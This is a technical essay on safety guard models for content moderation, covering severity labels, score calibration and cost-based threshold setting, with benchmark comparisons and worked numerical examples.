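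The published experiments don't show whether the ordinal heads help, because Tan and colleagues report no comparison with plain category heads. They compared embedding models and training data instead. Average F1 was 80.3 with Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone and 81.5 with both. The results by level on the Singlish benchmark are also incomplete, because LionGuard 2 has no level 2 score for hate or self-harm, although several competing systems do. Its F1 for sexual content is 77.2 at level 1 and 48.8 at level 2, while for misconduct it is 45.9 and 59.1.

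### How the mix of unsafe examples sets the boundary

Two datasets can use the same cut point and have the same share of unsafe texts, yet train different classifiers. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when *p* equals the true share of unsafe texts among texts like *x*. In terms of odds, that is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (unsafe share / safe share) × Σ *w_s* *g_s*(*x*) / *g*₀(*x*)

Here *g*₀(*x*) is how common a text like *x* is among safe texts, *g_s*(*x*) is how common it is among texts of severity *s*, and *w_s* is the share of unsafe examples that have severity *s*. A binary dataset doesn't record these shares, but they affect where the classifier's boundary falls.

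Suppose only the amount of practical detail in a response matters. This amount is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for safe responses, 1 for mild ones and 3 for severe ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the training data is unsafe, and the classifier flags any response it gives at least a 0.5 probability of being unsafe.

| Unsafe training examples | Flags from | Mild responses caught | Severe responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
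|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% mild, 10% severe | 0.60 | 66% | 99% | 27% |
| 10% mild, 90% severe | 1.44 | 33% | 94% | 8% |

The second classifier misses twice as many mild responses, although both datasets label every mild response unsafe. It also flags far fewer safe responses, so neither classifier is better in general. An operator who has only the binary labels can't tell which of the two boundaries a classifier trained on them will learn.

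The weights work the same way for categories. If half the unsafe examples are profanity, the classifier flags a text that resembles no other harm when the text is at least twice as typical of profanity as of safe text. For a category that makes up 1% of the unsafe examples, the text must be at least 100 times as typical of that category as of safe text. The classifier can therefore require much stronger evidence to flag a rare category than a common one, even if the rare category is more dangerous.

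### Detection rates by severity level

Yin and colleagues built BingoGuard's training data to control this mix, using their specialised models for each harmful level. To get starting examples for those models, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 300 harmful responses, which was enough to make it answer harmful requests. Chat models then rewrote its answers at each level, and 273 to 502 rewrites per level passed the human check. Part of this set went into the test data.

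In a second stage, the team looked for difficult examples. They trained a first guard on the initial responses and ran it on the new ones, starting at level 4 and working down to level 2. When the guard classified a harmful response as safe, that response replaced the original in the training data. The team also ran two existing guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on the replacement, and restored the original if all three guards classified the replacement as safe. This removes harmless responses, but it probably also removes some mild harms that existing guards tend to allow.

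The resulting test set shows what an overall recall figure combines. The figures are the percentage of harmful responses that each system flagged:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
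| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard (8B) | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

The low rates at level 1 may be acceptable, because the rubric for that level includes official statistics about ethnic groups, news coverage without graphic detail and mentions of toy weapons, which most policies would allow. BingoGuard itself flags only 19.3% of level 1 responses, and its binary training data included none. In early experiments, adding them to that data improved detection on BingoGuardTest but hurt performance on other benchmarks.

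Level 2 is more informative. It includes general instructions for invading someone's privacy and stereotyped descriptions of ethnic groups. Llama Guard 3 misses more than half of the level 2 responses and BingoGuard misses a quarter.

Three guards catch slightly less at level 4 than at level 3, which is surprising if severe harm is easier to recognise. Yin and colleagues looked at WildGuard's training data and suggest that most of its harmful examples are at levels 3 and 4. They offer this as a hypothesis and give no count of examples by level. It could explain why WildGuard catches only half of level 2, like the second classifier in the invented example, but not why level 4 is harder than level 3. With only 988 test responses, WildGuard's drop of 2.6 points from level 3 to level 4 could easily be chance, though Llama Guard 2's drop of 7.8 points is harder to dismiss.

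### Whether severity labels improve binary detection

In the abstract of the BingoGuard paper, Yin and colleagues write that including severity levels in training significantly improves detection. Their ablation, in which they retrain the guard without one component at a time, gives a more mixed answer. The first column of results is average F1 on three public response benchmarks, and the second is the detection rate on BingoGuardTest:

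| Version of BingoGuard | Public benchmarks | BingoGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, full training | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| 8B, without the severity task | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| 8B, without the difficult replacements | 82.1 | 75.9 |
| 3B, full training | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| 3B, without the severity task | 83.1 | 76.7 |

Removing the severity task changes every score by less than half a point, and three of the four scores go up. Yin and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the task has little or no influence on binary detection. Removing the difficult replacements lowers the 8B model's scores by 2.0 and 3.3 points, so choosing better unsafe examples did help. The abstract is therefore easier to defend if "severity levels" means the range of responses in the training data rather than the task of naming each response's level.

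This null result makes sense because the severity task supplied only 2,600 of BingoGuard's 54,897 training examples, so it had little weight. Also, once the cut point is fixed and there are plenty of binary labels, knowing whether a harmful response is level 3 or level 4 helps little in separating safe from unsafe. Severity labels might help more if binary examples were scarce, but the ablation doesn't test that.

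Training on binary labels did help with predicting severity. A guard trained only to predict severity scored 69.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, while BingoGuard, trained on both tasks, scored 78.4. Some of that gain may come from more data, since the severity-only guard wasn't trained on the roughly 52,000 binary examples. GPT-4o scored 54.3 with five worked examples in its prompt, so a general-purpose model of that generation couldn't easily replace a trained guard.

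Wang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result for SafeAtlas Guard, the model they built on their five-level labels. They trained several versions at three model sizes and averaged F1 over 11 outside benchmark tasks, most of which have binary labels:

| Training method | Average F1 across the three sizes |
|---|---|
| Binary | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five separate levels | 77.9–78.7 |
| Five separate levels, converted to a score | 79.6–80.9 |
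| Cumulative ordinal | 79.8–80.9 |
| Cumulative ordinal with softened labels | 80.4–81.2 |

The ten-point gap between the first two rows overstates the value of graded labels. The binary classifier trained only on examples from the lowest and highest levels, so it had fewer examples and none of the borderline ones, which are the most useful for placing a boundary. A fairer comparison would keep every example and merge the five levels into two. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of graded labels from the effect of training on borderline cases.

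The remaining rows are a better test of the loss functions because those versions all learned from five levels. Ordinary five-way training, with the level probabilities averaged into a score, does about as well as the cumulative ordinal model. Using a score adds one or two points compared with picking a single level. Some of that gain may come from setting a different threshold for each benchmark, which a score allows. The final guard's thresholds range from 20 to 65 on its 100-point scale.

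Softening the labels raises the score by up to 0.7 points. Instead of treating a text as exactly level 3, a soft label assigns about 53% probability to level 3, 22% to each neighbouring level and 1.5% to each end of the scale. This suits labels on which people often disagree by one level. On SafeAtlas-VL's own test set, the largest guard picks the exact level 71.5% of the time and comes within one level 96.6% of the time.

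In a separate check, five people assigned levels to 600 items. The guard's predictions matched their most common choice on 59.8% of items, compared with 52.5% for the dataset's original labels. Training seems to have averaged out some of the label errors. The levels track the chance of a violation, as expected of a scale built largely from guards' votes. On two existing datasets, the share of requests labeled unsafe rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 55.8% in the middle and 96.5% at the top.

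Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, define severity by consequences instead. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects groups and needs a national or international response. Under this definition, a response that leads to one person's death can be moderate. The team labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for severity and 19 harm categories, and trained a moderation model on them:

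| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Minor harm | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate harm | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe harm | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is 93% for the binary verdict and 85% for severity. But within severity, the model misses more than half the cases of minor harm and gives the wrong level to 36% of the severe cases. An operator could rely on this model to block unsafe content, but less so to send only the severe cases to a human.

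The new model is more accurate at binary classification than Llama Guard 2, which reaches 88% on the same test. The severity labels may not be the reason, because the new model was trained on data from the same source as the test and Llama Guard 2 was not. Comparing the new model with a binary model trained on the same examples would show whether the severity labels helped, but Ji and colleagues don't report that comparison.

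Under their annotation rule for category labels, annotators may leave out lesser harms when a pair involves harms of very different severity. A response that encourages serious violence and also causes minor psychological harm might carry only the violence label. Training with a multi-label loss would then teach the classifier to assign a low probability to psychological harm, even though the annotator had noticed it.

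### A third label from two binary classifiers

Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model-development team, used disagreement between classifiers to create the "controversial" label in Qwen3Guard. The team had noticed that the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affected the guard's verdicts on borderline texts, and that doubling this ratio made the guard more permissive. This is expected, because doubling the ratio halves the odds the guard assigns to "unsafe". A text with an unsafe probability of 0.60 would drop to 0.43 and no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

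The team split its training data into two halves. On each half it trained two models with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one flagged texts more readily than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on. If the two models disagreed on a text, it was labelled "controversial". The team later used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

Qwen describes the three labels as severity levels, but the middle one, like "needs caution" in *AEGIS*, can mark doubt rather than mild harm. The middle label is useful mainly because an operator can choose whether to count such texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

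This choice matters because public datasets use different cut points. Qwen compared the 4-billion-parameter guard with a version trained without the third label. These are the F1 scores on seven sets of prompts:

| Benchmark | Without "controversial" | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
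| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

On ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where borderline prompts are labeled more permissively, loose mode scores about ten points higher than the binary guard, which lacks the third label. On Aegis, loose mode scores almost eleven points lower than the binary guard, and strict mode scores nearly five points higher. The binary guard scores between the two modes on all three datasets because its single fixed boundary can't match both permissive and stricter labeling.

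The third label does not raise the averages in the last row, calculated from the published scores, if the operator has to keep the same mode throughout. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark, as Qwen does in its main results, raises the average to 89.4. With the better mode each time, the 8-billion-parameter guard averages 90.0 on prompts, ahead of the 87.0 for PolyGuard, a rival guard with a single mode. In either mode alone, it would average about 86, slightly behind PolyGuard.

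An operator who knows its own policy can legitimately pick the mode that fits. But this comparison picks the mode based on test scores, without a similar adjustment for the competing guards. A fairer comparison would use separate validation data to choose each mode and to adjust the competing guards' thresholds.

The results for responses are more robust. In the same ablation, strict mode alone averages 83.1 across seven response benchmarks, compared with 82.2 without the third label. Most of that gain comes from one test set of reasoning traces, where F1 rises from 77.1 to 82.5. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark adds only 0.3 points more. The Qwen team also finds that datasets disagree less about responses than about prompts. The team suggests that some dataset builders block risky prompts, while others let them through and rely on the model to answer safely.

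## Why the probability of "unsafe" is not a measure of severity

An operator whose guard has no severity levels can still adjust the threshold on its "unsafe" probability. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a moderation platform, treats this threshold as a continuous control over strictness and says that raising it filters out low-confidence detections. But a low-confidence detection can still be severe, and even a correct probability can be higher for a mild text than for a severe one.

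### What the score adds up

Suppose a text can have any severity level from 0 to 4, and the cut point is *c*. The ideal binary score is the total probability of all levels from the cut point upwards:

P(unsafe) = P(level = *c*) + P(level = *c* + 1) + … + P(level = 4)

Every level in the sum has the same weight, so moving probability from level 1 to level 4 leaves the total unchanged. In an invented example, one post is a plain playground insult and another reads "Tomorrow they'll all be sorry", which could be a song lyric or the announcement of a shooting.

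| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Score, cut point at 1 | Score, cut point at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Possible threat | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the cut point at level 1, both scores are correct, because 99 of 100 posts like the insult are violations, as are 60 of 100 posts like the possible threat. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to be more lenient towards mild content, the filter will still block the insult but let through the possible threat, which is the more dangerous post.

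The expected severity level, the sum of each level multiplied by its probability, is 1.01 for the insult and 2.30 for the possible threat. It ranks the possible threat higher, reversing the order given by the probabilities of "unsafe", but nobody can calculate it from those probabilities (0.99 and 0.60) alone. The probability and severity scores from Google's cloud filters can also differ. In the sample output, the blocked response has a 0.11 probability of hate speech, which Google rates negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which it rates low.

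### When one score can rank severity

The probability of "unsafe" does rank texts by severity if all the labels depend on a single underlying dimension. In the cumulative ordinal model, P(severity ≥ *k*) rises with the same score *f*(*x*) for every level *k*. A text that ranks above another at one cut point therefore ranks above it at all of them, and an ideal binary classifier ranks texts in the order of *f*(*x*) wherever the dataset builder put the cut.

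*Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (Clémençon and Achab, 2018) gives the general condition under which one score separates items above a cut from items below it as well as possible, for every cut on a continuous label scale. The labels must have a monotone likelihood ratio. For safety labels, this means that for any two severities, texts with higher scores must be relatively more common at the higher severity. If the condition holds, the expected severity is one of the scores that work. The insult and the possible threat violate it, because their order flips when the cut moves from level 1 to level 3.

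The condition holds, for example, when the severity label equals some function of the text plus random error unrelated to the text. Annotators who were equally unsure about every text would produce labels like this. But real texts differ in how ambiguous they are, and the possible threat is much more ambiguous than the insult.

Clémençon and Achab also give a counterexample in which no single score gives the best order at every cut. A feature has the same distribution at both ends of the severity scale, so the best order for a low cut is the reverse of the best order for the matching high cut. Something similar could happen to a classifier that detected only how heated a text is. Small talk and expert instructions for making a poison are both calm, while abusive rants, in the middle of the scale, are heated. Heated texts would then rank above calm ones if the cut were low and below them if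 it were high. Clémençon and Achab acknowledge that their condition is very difficult to check on real data.

### Several harms and saturated scores

Safety labels cover several kinds of harm, which is one obvious reason to doubt that a single dimension drives them. If the categories are independent, the probability that a text violates at least one of them is

P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p_n*)

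A text with a 0.6 chance of a mild violation in each of three categories has an "unsafe" probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. A text with a 0.8 chance of containing usable weapon instructions, and no other possible harm, has an "unsafe" probability of 0.80. The probability rises with the number of ways a text could break the rules, even if all of them are minor.

Saturation, where scores bunch up near 1, is a problem even with a single dimension. Suppose the cumulative ordinal model is exactly right and its boundaries are at 0, 2, 4 and 6. An operator who has only the level 1 probability and wants to block texts that are more likely than not to reach a given higher level should set the threshold at 0.88 for level 2, 0.982 for level 3 and 0.9975 for level 4. Levels 3 and 4 both fall above 0.982, so an error of one or two percentage points can move a text by a full level.

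Raw logits spread out probabilities that are close together near 1, but they rank texts in the same order. Binary training does little to make that order match severity, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of "unsafe" for an unsafe text approaches 1.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case of saturation in a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on text and images. The guard gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of zero or one. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold. The written reasoning has probably settled the answer before the guard reaches the verdict token, so the probability of that token measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, which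 it nearly always does.

### Tests on real guards

Yin and colleagues tested whether the "unsafe" probability rises with severity on BingoGuardTest by averaging it at each severity level for three guards: Llama Guard 3, BingoGuard and MD-Judge, which classifies only responses. The average did not rise steadily with severity for Llama Guard 3 or MD-Judge. BingoGuard's averages were better ordered, but they were above 0.9 at every level, as were Llama Guard 3's.

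Those averages probably cover only the responses that each guard flagged. Llama Guard 3 flags 10% of level 1 responses, and the rest presumably score below 0.5, so its average over all of level 1 could not exceed about 0.55. If the averages do cover only flagged responses, the test shows that the probability is a poor indicator of severity among those responses. More severe responses are still generally more likely to be flagged, as the detection rates by level show.

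Yin and colleagues also compared responses to the same query, which keeps the topic fixed. The test set has 279 queries with more than one response, and they counted how often the order by probability failed to match the order by severity:

| Guard | Queries with a mismatch | Share of 279 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 56 | 20% |
| MD-Judge | 70 | 25% |
| BingoGuard | 80 | 29% |

Random scores would produce a mismatch in at least half of the queries, so the probability carries some information about severity. But an operator who used it to pick the worst response to a query would still choose the wrong one fairly often.

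BingoGuard has the most mismatches even though it was trained on severity levels and its average scores are the best ordered. Averaging over many queries can hide reversals within them, and when most scores are close to 1, tiny differences decide the order. Yin and colleagues suspect the mismatches come from the training objective, which fits only "safe" or "unsafe" at the verdict token. BingoGuard learned severity as a separate task with its own output, and that output is the one to use for ranking. The severity training didn't eliminate the mismatches, and it may have reduced them a little or even increased them, since Yin and colleagues don't give the number for a version without it.

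Ding and colleagues tested the binary probability under more favorable conditions in FlexBench, where the same texts have strict, moderate and loose labels. They chose a new threshold for each guard and each set of labels, using separate validation data. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 with the strict labels to 75.2 with the moderate labels and 67.1 with the loose labels.

Most of that drop may have nothing to do with severity. Half the prompts are unsafe under the strict labels but only a quarter are under the loose ones, and F1 falls when unsafe items become rarer. If a guard always caught 83% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones, its F1 would drop from 83 to 71 for this reason alone. The threshold search also seems to have failed in places. WildGuard's F1 of 54.55 on responses with the moderate labels is exactly what a guard would get by flagging everything.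 The threshold chosen for the loose labels would have given WildGuard at least 56.

The ablation is more informative, because every version has the same loose, moderate and strict labels to predict. The figures are F1 averaged over the three:

| Training target | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores from 0 to 100 that agree with the binary label | 64.6 | 58.5 |
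| Severity scores from a language model, adjusted to fit the binary label | 77.9 | 77.7 |

For the second version, Ding and colleagues gave each safe text a random low score and each unsafe text a random high one. The resulting guard scores texts on a continuous scale, but its training scores contained no information about severity. It does no better than the binary version on prompts and worse on responses. Real severity scores add about 13 points, partly because they train the guard on the same rubric that defines the test labels, which the binary version was not trained on.

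### Calibration, and what pooling hides

A guard can also get the probability itself wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of texts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard scores 100 texts at 0.9, of which 70 are unsafe, and 300 texts at 0.2, of which 60 are unsafe. In the first bin, the guard's confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.7, a gap of 0.2. In the second, its confidence that the texts are safe and its accuracy are both 0.8, so the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05, or 5%.

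Scores with an ECE of zero can still be useless for ranking severity. The insult at 0.99 and the possible threat at 0.60 are both perfectly calibrated, yet the scores rank the insult above the threat. A guard that gave every text the dataset's average unsafe rate would also have an ECE of zero, but its scores couldn't even rank texts by their probability of being unsafe.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a guard scores each of 100 medical questions and 100 weapons questions at 0.5, and 20 of the medical questions and 80 of the weapons questions are unsafe. Half of the 200 questions are unsafe, so the pooled ECE is zero, although the score is off by 0.3 for each topic. A threshold of 0.5 blocks 80 safe medical questions, and a threshold of 0.6 lets through 80 unsafe weapons questions.

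Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with discrimination, for example by a lender whose predictions are right on average for a disadvantaged community but wrong for the members who would repay a loan. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in each group. The groups can overlap, which suits harm categories because a text can belong to several.

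Their algorithm starts from labelled examples and repeatedly corrects predictions that are off within some group. In the example with two topics, it would move the medical questions to 0.2 and the weapons questions to 0.8. This also makes the guard more accurate, lowering its Brier score (the average squared gap between score and outcome) from 0.25 to 0.16. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any starting predictor can be corrected this way without losing accuracy. The main practical limit is data. The guarantees apply only to groups above a minimum size, and the number of labelled examples needed grows quickly as that minimum shrinks. Rare categories, such as weapons of mass destruction, are therefore the hardest to correct.

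True severity levels can't serve as the groups for checking calibration. With the cut point at level 1, every level 3 text is unsafe, so a guard that reasonably gave an ambiguous one a probability below 1 would count as miscalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another 20%. It then rains on 80% of days in the first city and 20% in the second. The mayor of the rainier city could complain that its sunny days had been given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Groups have to be recognisable before the outcome is known, as a text's topic or language usually is.

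### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard calibration. It is now mostly of historical interest because the guards it covers date from 2023 and 2024. The study tested nine guards on 12 datasets, and looked only at binary verdicts because the guards and datasets define harm categories differently. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets, with WildGuard's at 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

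Most errors came from overconfidence, and several guards gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, seem to have caused underconfidence instead. On these, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high allows an error rate of at most 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same verdicts, WildGuard must have been underconfident about many correct ones.

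A high score for a response can also reflect the prompt more than the response itself. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a response that consisted of a single space, the average probability of "unsafe" was 37% after safe prompts and 84% after unsafe prompts.

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T*, and values above 1 pull confident scores back towards 0.5. They chose *T* on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the rest. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by those the guard gives to a blank input, then rescales them to sum to one. The table shows average ECE in per cent:

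| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

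Temperature scaling usually improved calibration slightly, more on responses than on prompts, though it made MD-Judge worse. Contextual calibration helped the three Llama Guards on prompts but made calibration much worse elsewhere. For example, WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and raises a prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

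Neither method could have fixed the severity ranking. For a given guard and task, each applies a single increasing function to every score, so the order of the texts stays the same. They can't fix the example with two topics either, because texts with equal scores still have equal scores afterward.

Newer guards are better calibrated, at least on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which masks parts of a text and compares how well it can reconstruct them if it assumes the text is safe and if it assumes the text is unsafe. Its average ECE on outside benchmarks is 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. It also makes fewer mistakes with a confidence above 90%. But it was trained on binary labels, and its score measures how much better "unsafe" explains the text than "safe" does, so a blatant insult can score as high as a guide to making explosives.

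*ProbGuard* (2026) changes what the score predicts by estimating safety risk from the first few tokens of a response, with a target derived from 16 sampled continuations. This is useful for stopping a harmful answer early, but the score is still a probability rather than a measure of severity.

Few studies report calibration by harm category or severity level. Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues report it by dataset, but datasets differ in cut point and writing style as well as topic. Na comes closer to comparing groups by reporting text and images separately for ResponseGuard, a guard that gives a score without written reasoning. Its pooled ECE is 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduces to 1.5%. Before scaling, its average confidence is 89.5% on text, where it is right 84.7% of the time, and 83.5% on images, where it is right 79.9% of the time. These gaps of 4.8 and 3.6 points are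 close to the pooled figure, so the pooled figure describes both groups fairly well. It is unknown whether this also holds for harm categories such as hate speech and weapons.

Testing calibration for severity would require a guard that outputs the probability that a text reaches each severity level. Of the texts the guard gives a 0.7 probability of reaching level 3, about 70% should be level 3 or higher, and likewise for every other level. LionGuard 2 outputs such probabilities for four of its categories, so anyone with graded labels could test it this way.

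## Setting thresholds when harms differ in cost

Even a guard with well-calibrated probabilities makes mistakes, and its threshold determines which kind it makes more often. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that content moderation always involves error, so platforms have to ask which error rates are reasonable and which kinds they prefer. Decision theory provides a way to calculate a threshold from that preference.

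### The rule for one kind of harm

Suppose a text has probability *p* of being unsafe. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Blocking is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold by choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. That decision may go against the most likely answer. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

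The right threshold on a calibrated score depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Choosing a threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, at 0.01 a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.8 a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. GLiGuard's threshold of 0.5 for every harm category would be right only if the two errors were equally bad in each category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) finds that guard models have much higher precision than recall across many domains, and concludes that they accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. That trade-off may suit a profanity filter, but it is hard to defend for weapons instructions.

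Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. For example, a moderation team could assign a cost of 1 to each false alarm for losing a user's goodwill, and also a benefit of 1 to each correct pass for keeping it. If a miss costs 99, counting the goodwill twice raises the threshold from 0.01 to 0.02.

The rule also needs probabilities that hold for live traffic, where unsafe texts are usually much rarer than in training data. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds:

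live odds = score odds × (odds of unsafe in live traffic / odds of unsafe in training data)

If a guard is trained on data that is half unsafe and deployed where 1% of texts are unsafe, a score of 0.9 corresponds to only an 8% probability that a text is unsafe, and a score of 0.5 to 1%. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without knowing it. This conversion assumes that only the share of unsafe texts has changed, so it fails if the unsafe texts were mostly severe in training but are mostly mild in deployment.

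### One threshold for two kinds of harm

An operator that filters both profanity and weapons instructions might assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm in either category, a loss of 1 to a miss for profanity, and a loss of 99 to a miss for weapons instructions. The right thresholds are then 0.5 for profanity and 0.01 for weapons instructions.

If the operator has to use one threshold, and the two categories are equally common at every score, the average miss costs 50 and the best threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. That is too low for profanity and too high for weapons instructions. The operator would block a text with a 30% chance of being a profanity violation, although blocking it has an expected cost of 0.70 and letting it through has an expected cost of 0.30. The operator would also let through a text with a 1.5% chance of containing weapons instructions, at an expected cost of 1.49, compared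 with 0.99 for blocking it.

The table shows the total expected cost for 1,000 texts in each category, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Threshold | Profanity | Weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 250 | 12,500 | 12,750 |
| 0.01 for both | 490 | 495 | 985 |
| 0.02 for both | 480 | 500 | 980 |
| 0.5 for profanity, 0.01 for weapons | 250 | 495 | 745 |

The compromise costs 32% more than separate thresholds, and nearly all of the extra cost comes from blocking harmless texts in the profanity category. The gap will differ in practice because real scores aren't spread evenly. A multi-label guard can avoid the extra cost by applying the rule separately to each category, using that category's costs, as *From Data to Decision* (2025) suggests for different types of failure in optical networks. A binary guard has only one score, so it can't use separate thresholds unless another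 system first identifies the category.

### Adding severity to the rule

A single threshold assumes that costs depend on the deployment, not on the document. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies how to keep poisoned documents out of the material a language model retrieves, states this assumption explicitly. It treats the ratio of the two costs as a governance decision and illustrates this with ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which correspond to thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.05.

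This assumption fails when harms differ in severity, because the cost of a miss then depends on the text. Elkan's general principle still works. If C_*k* is the cost of missing a text at severity level *k*, the system should flag a text when

Σ P(level = *k*) × C_*k* ≥ P(safe) × C_FP

where the sum covers all unsafe levels. Two posts with the same probability of being unsafe can then need different decisions:

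| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(unsafe) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost of a miss | 1 | 50 |
| Expected cost of letting it through | 0.3 | 15 |
| Expected cost of blocking it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cheaper action | let through | block |

No threshold on P(unsafe) can produce these two decisions, because a threshold of 0.3 or lower blocks both posts and a higher one allows both. Knowing the average cost of a miss doesn't help either. That average is 25.5, which gives each post an expected miss cost of 7.65, so the operator would block both.

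How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgement. Operators will rarely have a precise figure, but they often don't need one. Blocking post B is right whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so two people who put the ratio at 20 and at 200 would both block it.

The same method works for an operator that wants to allow mild content. For each severity level, the operator subtracts the harm of blocking a text from the harm of letting it through. The difference is negative for content it would rather allow. Suppose the differences are −1 for level 0, −0.5 for level 1, and 1, 10 and 50 for levels 2 to 4. The playground insult, which is almost certainly level 1, has an expected difference of −0.48, so the system allows it. "Tomorrow they'll all be sorry", which has a 50% chance of being level 4, has an expected difference of 25.6, so the system blocks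 it. Raising the threshold on P(unsafe) to 0.8 instead blocked the insult and allowed the second post.

### Whether a binary decision needs only a binary label

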